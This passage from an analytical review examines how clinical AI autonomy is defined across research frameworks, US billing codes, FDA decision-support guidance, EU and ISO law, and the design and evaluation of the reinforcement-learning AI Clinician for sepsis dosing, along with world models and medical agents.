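In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to including the supervisor. They ask researchers to describe autonomy separately for the robot, the AI, the workflow and human authority. The robot's entry covers its sensing, planning and physical actions, and the AI's entry covers the advice, rankings and explanations it can give. The workflow entry records how much of the process can run without someone constantly involved. The authority entry records who chooses the goals, who signs off risky actions, who can overrule the system and who answers for the result. Like earlier defenders of profiles, they reason that a single label can hide differences in each dimension.

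One example is a robot that scans the thyroid gland with ultrasound, from a study that aimed at "fully autonomous" scanning. The robot moves the probe itself, and the software detects nodules and extracts the features that doctors use to grade them. "Fully autonomous" is a fair description of how the probe moves, but not of how the patient is diagnosed, because safety staff supervise the scan and clinicians compare and interpret the findings.

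The authority dimension captures a difference that the binary method misses. A closed-loop AI Clinician with a doctor at the bedside and one with a doctor on call would have the same entries for what the software and pumps can do, but different entries for how far treatment runs without human input and who can override it in time. The dimensions also separate the AI from the robot, which makes sense for a machine with a moving arm. For software with no body, such as the AI Clinician used as an adviser, the robot entry is blank.

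However, Wu and colleagues then move from the profile to a single scale, ranking systems as having low, assistant, task-based or high autonomy. They describe the rank as a balance in which human intervention lowers autonomy and the robot's competence raises it. It is unclear where the scale would place a system that is highly competent but waits for a doctor's approval before every dose.

Their own ratings show that one label can cover different human roles. They rate nine examples of trial evidence, and four get "low to assistant autonomy". One of the four is a robot for injecting a drug under the retina, where the surgeon steers the instrument and makes every clinical decision. Another is a soft exoskeleton for people recovering from a stroke, where the therapist sets the training plan and supervises while the patient walks. A hospital would have to train and staff for these quite differently.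 The table of ratings also describes the human's role in words, which is more informative than the label.

The proposal is stronger on evidence. Wu and colleagues want researchers to assess autonomy task by task, using measures suited to the setting and no universal cut-offs. For a robot doing a bounded task, these measures include how often it succeeds, how often a person has to intervene and how often it stops for safety. For a system running a multi-step workflow, they include patients' outcomes and whether the system passes the right cases to a human. The intervention rate is also a check on the profile, because a machine described as executing a task alone does not do so if a person has to intervene every few minutes.

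### Comparing profiles and choosing weights

The main practical complaint about profiles is that they are hard to compare. One profile clearly exceeds another only if it is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The closed-loop AI Clinician exceeds both other systems in the table in this way, but the screener and the adviser cannot be ordered, since each has a 1 on a function where the other has a 0. Scoring each of four functions 0 or 1 gives 16 possible profiles, and 55 of the 120 possible pairs cannot be ordered. Rating each function on Sheridan's ten levels would give 10,000 possible profiles and far more such pairs.

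Weighting the functions removes most of the ties, but someone has to choose the weights. The screener monitors and selects, while the adviser monitors and generates, so the screener scores as more autonomous exactly when selecting has a larger weight than generating. No experiment can show that choosing a result should count for more than thinking of a treatment. A regulator worried about unreviewed errors would give selecting a large weight, a surgeon worried about physical injury might favour executing, and a researcher interested in what machines can contribute to medicine might favour generating. The simple totals above weight all functions equally, which is also a value judgement.

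Profiles by function also ignore how difficult each function is. Nagy and Haidegger adapt a framework for unmanned vehicles that scores independence from humans, complexity of the environment and complexity of the mission, each from 1 to 10. Their version for surgery ranges from moving pegs on a training board to stopping acute bleeding in living tissue. A robot that did the peg exercise alone would get four 1s, the same as a closed-loop sepsis system. Nagy and Haidegger account for difficulty with two further scales, for the environment and the task, but each added scale makes it harder to rank two systems.

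Regulation is a further difficulty, because a rule needs a threshold that a product either meets or does not, and IEC provides none. A manufacturer can learn a lot from classifying its device this way, but the classification has no pass or fail result. IEC calls its report informative and rules out using it as the basis for a testing procedure. In 2017 it considered high autonomy in medical equipment too new and fast-changing for general standardisation.

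Defenders of profiles can reasonably reply to most of this that nobody needs the total. A doctor interprets a patient's sodium and haemoglobin separately, as evidence about particular organs or processes, rather than adding them together, and a hospital can read a profile in the same way. Each function can then have its own requirements. If the machine executes, the hospital needs to know how fast a person can step in. If it selects without review, the hospital needs error rates for the results that nobody checks. IEC's guidance already points in this direction, with separate advice on the operator's situational awareness, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction. It also warns that greater autonomy can reduce safety. Airlines often introduced autonomy to control risk, but in numerous cases it was a major contributor to a fatal accident.

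The complaint about value judgements applies at least as strongly to single ranks. Festor and colleagues rank the anaesthetic pump above the AI Clinician, and Shujaat's dental checklist defaults to a component's highest level of delegated execution. Both in effect give execution the most weight. That may be the right choice for deciding who has to watch the patient, but the level doesn't show that a choice was made. A reader can't recover the profile from a rank, but can derive a rank for a particular purpose from the profile, as the review of FDA-cleared surgical robots does when it defines its levels by who generates, selects, executes and monitors.

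This reply is weaker for anyone who must make a yes-or-no decision. A hospital can use all four ratings when it plans its staffing, but a regulator deciding whether a product may be sold, or an insurer deciding whether to pay for a test that no doctor read, must combine them into one answer and justify the method.

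## Autonomy as defined by payers, regulators and the law

If autonomy is a category that depends on a system's stated output and on who is responsible for the result, an insurer or regulator can classify a system from documents, without observing it in use. The assessor reads the developer's statement of intended use, the labelling, the supporting studies and sometimes a contract, all of which can be done before the system is used with any patient.

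Insurers, device regulators and courts classify systems for different purposes. An insurer wants to know whether a physician did work that it should pay for. A device regulator needs to know whether it has to review the product, and a court needs to know whom to hold liable. They therefore set different boundaries between categories, and some do not use the word "autonomy".

### Billing categories in the United States

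American doctors and hospitals bill insurers with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a code set that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. CPT's Appendix S sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous categories. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, only one AI-classified code existed when the panel first considered this taxonomy in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43, in fields including cardiology and insulin dosing, and it revised the taxonomy in May 2026.

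The revised text, AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, classifies software by its output and that output's role in care. It defines a "derived parameter" as a quantity or category that the software outputs, such as an index, score or classification. An output is "clinically meaningful" if documentation shows that it contributes to the patient's management.

Software is assistive if it provides clinically relevant data without deriving a parameter, interpreting the data or drawing a conclusion. A physician or another qualified professional must interpret the output and write the report.

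Software is augmentative if it derives a parameter that differs in kind from the input. For example, it might estimate from a heart scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Adding, averaging or measuring is not enough, so a program that averages ten blood pressure readings would not qualify. The developer should show that the parameter is equivalent to one already in clinical use or, if it is new, that it affects how doctors manage patients.

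Software is autonomous if it derives parameters and also generates clinically meaningful interpretations by itself, with no physician involved at the time. It should establish a definitive diagnosis or recommend specific management, and it may go on to start that management. AMA divides this category into three levels:

- At level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or specific management, and a physician uses her judgement to implement or reject the recommendation.
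- At level II, the software is about to act, and it must give the physician a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action first, for example through an alert.
- At level III, the software starts the action automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes. A physician still reviews its performance, typically over several interventions.

Software at Level I only makes recommendations, but the AMA still classes it as autonomous because it applies the word "automatically" to the algorithm's work in getting from input to output. The software can do that work without a physician, even if a physician then decides whether to follow the recommendation. The AI Clinician, which proposes specific doses for a doctor to accept or ignore, could plausibly qualify for Level I.

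### What the 2026 revision changed

The previous wording appears in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025). The main differences are these:

| | 2025 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of classification | The work a machine does for the physician | The software's output and its role in care |
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysis or conclusions | Provides relevant data without a derived parameter, interpretation or conclusion |
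| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data, which a physician must interpret and report | Derives a parameter different in kind from the input; existing codes usually cover the physician's work |
| Autonomous | Draws conclusions, which may be only a likelihood of disease | Gives a definitive diagnosis or recommends specific management |
| Level I | Offers options that a physician can contest and must act on | Makes recommendations that a physician implements or rejects |
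| Level II | Initiates options, with an alert or a chance to override | Allows a reasonable chance to cancel before the action |
| Level III | Initiates management unless a physician takes the initiative to contest it | Works the same way, but a physician must also oversee and review performance |

The change to the autonomous category seems the most important. Under the old wording, software could be autonomous if it independently reported the likelihood of a disease for someone else to use in making a diagnosis. AMA now expects a diagnosis or a specific recommendation, and it lists "likelihood of" among the phrases that assistive software may use. A retinal program that reported only a probability of disease, such as 80%, would therefore be harder to classify as autonomous. IDx-DR should still qualify, because its positive result comes with a referral. AMA's 2025 table gave retinal imaging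 as its example of an autonomous service.

Applicants and reviewers had mainly asked for a clearer boundary between assistive and augmentative software. The revision helps, but some ambiguity remains. Assistive outputs may include the phrase "risk for", but risk scores are augmentative. In 2025, the AMA's example of assistive software was a program that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram. The new definitions seem to make such a program augmentative if it reports its result as a score.

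### Who answers for the decision

Legal liability, which the billing categories do not assign, is central to another well-known definition. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI systems in healthcare as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability.

The liability condition makes sense for retinal screening. If the software misses disease and a patient later loses some of her sight, it would be odd to blame the primary care doctor, who could not have interpreted the photographs herself. The company set the threshold and tested the software, so it is better placed to answer for the error.

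Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, and the company hosts the article on its website, so he has a commercial interest in how people define such products. How this interest might affect the definition is unclear. Accepting liability costs the company money, but it removes a reason for doctors to refuse the product. Under this definition, a competitor that declines liability also can't call its system autonomous.

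The definition's liability condition works better as a demand on companies that want to sell unsupervised software than as a description of what a system does. Suppose two companies sell identical screeners, no human checks the results of either, and only one company accepts liability. By this definition, only that company's screener is autonomous. Yet patients screened with the other product face the same risk of an unreviewed error, and it is less clear who would compensate them.

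Festor and colleagues' table of levels uses a single column to show both who makes the final decision and who bears the burden of responsibility. The entry changes from "Human" to "AI" at level 3. This is reasonable as an account of who decides the dose, but it is hard to apply to responsibility because software cannot pay compensation or lose a medical licence.

Verdicchio and Perin object on principle that a responsible agent must be able to deliberate and recognise a decision as its own, which requires self-awareness that AI systems lack. They also cite the practical worry that blaming the system lets the people who built and used it escape responsibility. Read charitably, "AI" in the table stands for the developer, but Festor and colleagues do not specify this.

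Bitterman, Aerts and Mak instead specify who is liable. At level 3 of their scale, conditional automation, the clinician and the developer share liability. This fits the division of work, because the software makes the decisions and the clinician serves as the backup. They don't specify how liability should be divided if, say, the software sends its alert late and the clinician then responds slowly.

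### The American test of independent review

The FDA reaches the subject indirectly, by deciding whether decision support software is a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, which frees it from FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's page for its current guidance on the exclusion, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a consultancy's transcript of the text, dated 29 January. The guidance does not bind anyone, but the four criteria it explains come from the statute. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all of them:

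1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

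The criterion about images applies regardless of how autonomous the software is. IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the eye, and software that only marks a suspicious spot for a radiologist are both devices because they analyse images. The FDA also treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern.

Independent review bears more directly on who decides. The FDA recommends that the developer state the intended users and patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. The description should include the results of clinical validation and enough about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients. For each patient, the output should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected values. These recommendations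 apply even if the algorithm is proprietary or very complex. A doctor using a sepsis adviser, for example, would need to know whose records the model was trained on and whether any of her patient's blood results were missing when it calculated the dose.

The FDA also does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It cites automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert prompted them. The FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA had previously attached this limit to the criterion on recommendations. Moving it changed little in practice, and the FDA still has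 not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking and a few test results can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests several options for intravenous fluids is also exempt, provided it meets the independent-review criterion. The AI Clinician recommends fluids too, but for critically ill patients and in four-hour windows, so it would probably count as a device. A developer could dispute this because "time-critical" is not defined.

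Before the FDA's 2026 guidance, exempt software could offer only a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A single recommendation leaves the clinician less to decide than a list does, so the protection now depends more on her ability to review the reasoning behind it.

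### "Varying levels of autonomy" in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and applies only to systems that meet the definition. The definition does not refer to any list of levels. A recital explains that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and can operate without human intervention.

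The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets this as a low threshold that excludes only systems that depend on full manual involvement. A system still qualifies if a person enters all the data manually, provided it generates an output that no human has "explicitly and exactly specified". This resembles the point at which Festor and colleagues say autonomy begins, but the Commission uses it to decide whether the law applies. The AI Clinician would meet the threshold both as an adviser and as a closed loop. IDx-DR would also meet it, because the Act does not require a system to keep learning after release. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

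Most clinical software therefore easily meets the Act's requirement of autonomy. The separate requirement that a system infer how to generate its outputs probably excludes more products. The Act does not cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A pump that adjusts the flow of an anaesthetic might count as autonomous, since nobody specifies each change in flow, and still fall outside the Act if engineers wrote all its rules.

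The Act's strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm's analysis, explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most AI medical devices need this assessment. The classification does not depend on autonomy, so a system that leaves every dose to a doctor can have the same legal status under the Act as a closed-loop system.

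The level of autonomy matters more for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use, and the Commission says the level of autonomy is an important consideration when providers devise oversight measures. The Commission also recognises that human involvement can be indirect, as when a person delegates a task to a system and supervises it. Oversight of a retinal screener need not require a specialist to reread every photograph, but the provider would have to explain what replaces that review.

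Providers must also enable the people who oversee a system to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, criticises how the Act divides this duty between providers and deployers, the organisations that use a system. It argues that focusing on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that an awareness requirement will be hard for regulators to enforce. For example, a provider can warn doctors not to trust the output too readily, but the hospital decides how many cases they must review in an hour.

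These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. According to the business federation FEDIL, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Industry groups had asked lawmakers to regulate these products through device law alone. Lawmakers refused, but they allowed the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where device law already has equivalent ones. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, so the rules could change again before the duties begin.

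### A stricter vocabulary

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, defines autonomy much more strictly. Under the standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own "intended domain of use or goal" without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that works without human intervention under specified conditions is automated. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, which applies to a system constrained by external intervention, control or oversight.

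A note in the ISO/IEC standard describes AI systems as having "varying levels of automation". European lawmakers use almost the same phrase, but with "autonomy" in place of "automation". Under ISO/IEC's definitions, IDx-DR is automated rather than autonomous, because people fixed its task and it cannot choose another. A closed-loop sepsis system with no doctor on call would also be automated, as long as it could not change its goal or the kind of patient it treats.

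An authorised medical device probably could not meet this definition of autonomy, because regulators authorise a device for an intended use that its developer has stated. A device that began to treat other patients or pursue a different goal would be operating outside its authorisation. The definition marks a real difference between carrying out a task alone and choosing the task, but it can't help a hospital or insurer sort the products on sale.

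### Choosing the label

Intended use, like a level of autonomy, describes what should happen, and it does not change when busy doctors on a ward approve doses without reading them. The FDA's criterion also concerns the reliance the developer intends. The agency notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but most of its advice is about what information to supply. Experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians do review that basis.

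The developer has considerable freedom to choose the category, because software can use the same calculation to produce different outputs. For example, a model might estimate a patient's risk of heart failure. If the software shows a score from 0 to 100, it has derived a parameter and looks augmentative under Appendix S. If it shows only the words "at risk for heart failure", the developer could present it as assistive. If it interprets the score and recommends a specific treatment, it may be autonomous at level I.

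European law gives the provider a similar power. An AI component inside a larger product can be high-risk if it has a safety function, and under the 2026 amendment, whether it has one depends on the purpose the provider sets for it. A provider that describes its component as a convenience feature may therefore avoid the high-risk category. However, Taylor Wessing notes that the component still counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety.

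Developers may have reason to stress the clinician's control when they want to avoid FDA review, and the software's independence when they want insurers to pay for a test that no physician reads. An assessor who compares a company's regulatory and billing documents might notice if they describe the same product inconsistently.

Some categories are harder for companies to manipulate than others. A company cannot turn software that reads retinal photographs into exempt decision support by calling its output advice, because the exemption's criterion on images depends on the software's input. The AMA requires documentation that an output contributes to patient management, and its panel reviews each application for a code. The most reliable tests concern facts that an outsider can check, such as what data the software takes in.

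### A line known in advance

Lawyers have good reason to accept these weaknesses, because people need to know who will be liable for an error before it happens. Doctors need to know this to decide whether to use a system, insurers to set premiums, and companies to price their products. If the category depended on how often doctors actually overrode the system, the same product could be advisory in one hospital and autonomous in another, and its status could change during a busy winter. A doctor might learn which rules had applied to her only after a patient sued.

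A written category, like a fixed level, also allows a lapse in supervision to count as a failure. If the intended use requires a doctor to review each dose but the hospital schedules too few doctors to do so, an injured patient can point to that shortfall.

Verdicchio and Perin propose a liability rule that relies partly on the software's documents. They consider a doctor who misses a cancer because her imaging software failed to flag it. Under what they call the principle of confidence, she may rely on the software much as a surgeon relies on other members of the team, without constantly checking their work. She is no longer protected from liability if there are concrete signs that the software is wrong, or if she uses it outside its authorised scope. The documents state that scope, so she can know it beforehand.

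In applying this rule, a court could use the intended use on the software's label to decide what the doctor was supposed to do, but it would need evidence about the software's performance to decide whether her confidence was reasonable. Verdicchio and Perin concede that it may be too early to presume that AI systems are normally reliable. They also acknowledge that a doctor may have to examine the software's conclusion before she can notice signs of error, which reduces the benefit of being allowed to rely on it.

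The AMA's billing categories, by design, do not depend on how the software arrived at its output. A program that follows a dosing table written by doctors belongs in the same category as one that learned its policy from thousands of patient records if both give the same kind of recommendation. This makes sense for billing, since the physician's share of the work may be identical. It is less satisfactory for a doctor who wants to know where the recommendation came from, because she can look up the reasoning behind the table, while the learned policy may recommend something no doctor ever proposed.

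## Autonomy as what the system works out for itself

When doctors write a dosing table, they choose every dose in it. When a policy is learned from patient records, people choose the records, the goal and the learning method, but not the doses. If autonomy means how much a system works out for itself, a program that uses the learned policy has more autonomy than one that uses the table, even if both only advise.

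The best-known statement of this view is in a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They describe an agent as something that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, and say it lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own observations and learning. Teaching slides from UMBC, an American university, describe autonomous behaviour as "determined by its own experience". According to the slides, an agent still needs enough built-in knowledge to survive, and *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a set of notes on the textbook, states that complete autonomy is seldom needed in practice. A dosing system that started with no knowledge would have to learn which doses are dangerous by trying them on patients.

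Latitude here means the room that people leave a system to settle something itself. The retinal screener IDx-DR has fairly little latitude, because its separate detectors look for signs of disease that doctors had already identified. A single network trained on whole photographs would have more, and would count as more autonomous on this view, even if the clinic used it in the same way.

### Learning without a specification

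Festor and colleagues hold that autonomy arises when a system does not work to a precise human specification. This is close to Russell and Norvig's criterion, but the two can differ. Suppose engineers write equations for the circulation by hand, and a program searches them for the best dose. Russell and Norvig would give the program little autonomy because it relies on its designers' knowledge, but it has more under Festor and colleagues' criterion because nobody specified the dose. The reverse is true of software that learns to recognise skin tumours from labelled examples, because it learns its own rule but the labels specify the right answer for every example. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) argues similarly that a system that can refuse to answer is more autonomous if it learned when to refuse than if developers attached a separate rule.

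Doctors traditionally treated sepsis by fairly specific rules that an engineer could program. According to Habli and colleagues, they aimed for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg. They gave fluids until more fluid no longer helped, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and then started vasopressors if the patient was still in shock. But doctors have gradually come to doubt that one pressure target suits every patient, so the developers of the AI Clinician specified survival as the final aim and let the algorithm work out the doses.

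By this criterion the AI Clinician is clearly autonomous, but in the levels that Festor and colleagues set out in the same paper it is at level 1 as an adviser, below the anaesthetic pump. They also call reinforcement learning systems autonomous because they "have the potential to intervene on patients", which concerns what a system might do later. They do not reconcile these three ideas, and they arguably use one word for who acts, who worked out the action, and who might act in future. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of doctors' responses to the AI Clinician, calls its dosing suggestions "semi-autonomous", which could refer to any of these.

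### What people fixed in the AI Clinician

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that people have to define the patient's possible states, the possible actions and the reward before a reinforcement learning algorithm can learn anything about sepsis. *AI Clinician optimal treatment*, a copy of the original 2018 AI Clinician paper with its methods, shows how many choices these definitions involved.

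People made all the choices at the step called "the world". The developers used 17,083 admissions of adults with sepsis from five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. They defined sepsis as an infection suspected by doctors, together with organ failure by a standard score. They limited the system to choosing fluids and vasopressors, because covering other treatments, such as controlling the source of the infection, would have needed far more data.

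The developers also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. These patients were often very ill and on high doses of vasopressors, which the doctors stopped once they judged further treatment futile. The doctors were no longer trying to keep these patients alive, so the algorithm could have learned the wrong thing from their decisions.

For the knowledge representation, the developers chose 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments already given. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour windows and averaged or added up the measurements in each. A clustering algorithm then grouped windows with similar values into 750 patient states. The developers used statistical criteria to help choose this number, since more than 1,000 states would have left too few patients in many of them. The algorithm formed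 the groups without a doctor defining what any state means, but it used only the variables that people gave it.

The developers divided each of the two treatments into five options, no drug and four dose ranges, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. The ranges are quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. For fluids, the lowest range is 1 to 50 mL in four hours and the highest is anything above 530 mL. Each recommendation refers to the median dose in its range, so the system cannot adjust a dose within a range.

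### How the policy came out of the records

The system receives a reward of +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. It receives no reward for intermediate results such as better blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defend this choice by citing trials in which improving such short-term measures led to worse survival. They note that junior doctors need frequent reminders that a treatment that improves these measures may not be the best one.

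The algorithm estimated how patients respond to treatment by counting. If patients in one state received a certain combination 200 times and 30 of them were in another particular state four hours later, the estimated probability of that move is 30/200, or 15%. The developers then calculated how good a policy is with the value equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s′, s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

- V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the total discounted reward to expect for a patient in s whom the policy treats from then on.
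- s is the patient's state now, and s′ is a possible state four hours later.
- a is one of the 25 dose combinations.
- π(s, a) is the probability that the policy π chooses a in state s.
- T(s′, s, a) is the probability that a patient in s moves to s′ after receiving a.
- R(s′) is the reward for reaching s′, which is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 for any other state.
- γ is the discount factor, which the developers set at 0.99, so a survival that comes at the fifteenth step counts as about 87.
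- Σₐ and Σₛ′ mean adding up over all actions and all next states.

V appears on both sides because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it. The algorithm started with a random policy and calculated the value of every state. It then switched to the action with the highest expected return in each state, and repeated both steps until the policy stopped changing.

The developers limited what the algorithm could choose by excluding any transition that occurred fewer than five times in the records, which Komorowski and colleagues describe as a safety measure. Doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third. In those 237 states, the system departs most from ordinary practice and has relatively few cases to learn from.

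| Step | What people fixed | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| World | Adults with sepsis in intensive care, two treatments, survival as the aim | Nothing |
| Knowledge representation | 48 variables, four-hour windows, the number of states, the grid of doses | Which records belong to the same state |
| Model | Reward, discount factor, exclusion of rare transitions | How states follow one another under each treatment, and which dose to recommend in each state |
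| Prediction | Who sees the advice and what they may do with it | Nothing further, since the developers computed the policy beforehand |

The system has never treated a patient. It learned from what Boston doctors did between 2001 and 2012. Under a strict reading of "its own experience", learning from other people's experience would lower its autonomy, though its policy still differs from any those doctors followed.

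### Judging a policy that nobody has used

To test the policy, the developers used weighted importance sampling, which estimates one policy's value from records that another policy produced. At each step, it divides the probability that the AI's policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would. It multiplies these ratios over the patient's course, so patients count for more when their doctors treated them as the AI would have. If the policy always followed the AI's recommendation, a single disagreement would reduce a patient's weight to zero, so the developers evaluated a softened version that follows it 99% of the time.

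The researchers built 500 models from different groupings of the Boston data and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the AI recommended. Patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time if doctors had followed the AI.

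These results are weaker than they look. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that, by the same method, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method scores the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They said the AI's policy does not benefit in this way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. Their reply is reasonable about the no-drug policy, but it also means that the method can score a policy on an unrepresentative set of patients. The AI's advantage also varied with the grouping. When the developers kept the AI's policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different groupings, the AI's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in only 66.4% of cases.

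Komorowski and colleagues also checked the transition probabilities by simulating 2.5 million virtual patients under the doctors' policy. The simulation predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' treatments, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the AI chose the treatments.

### World models

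The table of transition probabilities is a simple world model, a learned predictor of how a patient's state changes after a given action. Komorowski and colleagues do not use the term, but they describe the AI Clinician as learning "to predict patient dynamics given specific treatment decisions". Newer world models replace the table with neural networks that can work with continuous measurements, images or whole health records. *Medical world models* (2026) calls these models internal simulators of patients and their possible futures.

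*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives a compact definition for sepsis dosing:

W: (sₜ, aₜ) → p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's state at time t, aₜ is a treatment under consideration, sₜ₊₁ is the next state and oₜ is the later clinical outcomes. Given the state and the treatment, the model W returns p, the probability of each next state and outcome.

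A model that makes a one-off prediction does not take the action aₜ as an input. It estimates a patient's risk under the care similar patients usually receive. *EHRWorld* (2026) calls such models "passive observers" because they forecast outcomes from a fixed record and cannot show how the patient would respond to different care.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A patient with sepsis has low blood pressure, and the doctor can give a large volume of fluid or start a vasopressor. In past records, 80% of similar patients received fluid and 20% received the vasopressor. The world model predicts three possible states four hours later:

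| State after four hours | Chance after fluid | Chance after vasopressor | Survival from that state | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure, excess fluid | 90% | 0% | 70% | 40 |
| Normal pressure, no excess fluid | 0% | 70% | 90% | 80 |
| Still in shock | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0 |

The values use the AI Clinician's rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, so a 70% chance of survival gives 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. With γ at 0.99, the value of giving fluid is 0.99 × (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0) = 35.6, and the value of giving the vasopressor is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0) = 55.4. A system that plans with this model recommends the vasopressor, even though fluid is more likely to restore the patient's pressure within four hours.

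The predicted chance of survival is 68% with fluid and 78% with the vasopressor. A one-off prediction from the same records would be 70%, the average under past practice, which gives no reason to prefer either treatment. A program that copied the doctors' usual choice would give fluid. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* similarly criticizes policies learned directly from records for mainly capturing associations between patients' states and what clinicians did.

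Planning further ahead gives the system more freedom to choose. The AI Clinician chooses among 25 combinations in each window, so three windows allow 25³ = 15,625 courses of treatment. Doctors may have used every step in a course, but never in that order. A planner can compare such courses and recommend one that no patient has received.

The errors also grow as the system plans further ahead. If each step of a forecast were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, a fifteen-step forecast would be right at every step only about 46% of the time. *Medical world models* warns that long-range predictions can become unreliable for this reason and calls for models that represent their uncertainty.

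Recent experiments mostly show that world models can learn patterns from records. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) presents EHR-WM, a small model built from intensive-care and other hospital records. Its simulated patients kept much of the structure of real ones over time. Changing the treatments changed the simulated patients' courses, but this does not establish that real patients would respond the same way. According to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), developers still build most such systems from retrospective data, and causal inference remains a major obstacle to wide clinical use.

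### Medical agents in 2026

Developers have also begun to build medical agents around large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. These agents can break a task into steps, use other software and revise their work. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 studies of such agents, mainly in medical imaging.

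Zhu and colleagues define a medical agent by six modules: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and action reflection. Because the agent never observes the patient's condition directly, it uses these modules to estimate that condition from images, reports and the outputs of tools. It acts on the estimate, for example by running a program that outlines a tumour, and then uses the result to revise the estimate. The AI Clinician's developers also acknowledged that the record captures only part of a patient's physiology, but their model treats the recorded state as if it were complete.

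The survey also proposes three levels of autonomy. At level 1, the agent makes suggestions that a clinician must confirm. At level 2, it splits up a task and uses tools by itself, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. At level 3, it runs a whole workflow, from checking the quality of an image to scheduling follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions.

The modules describe what an agent can work out, whereas the levels mostly describe what clinicians let it do. An agent with all six modules that only drafts reports would be at level 1. IDx-DR checks its own photographs and returns a result that no specialist reads, which covers part of a level 3 workflow. However, it does not make plans or choose tools.

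Zhu and colleagues report that no current system fully reaches level 3, and they describe agents that improve themselves in clinical use as an aspiration. Their survey is good evidence of what researchers are building, but its definition and levels are proposals for sorting that work. They also express an agent's readiness as a function of how many agents cooperate, how deeply each one works through a task, and how many tools and data sources it can reach, but they don't specify the function, so nobody could use it to calculate a score.

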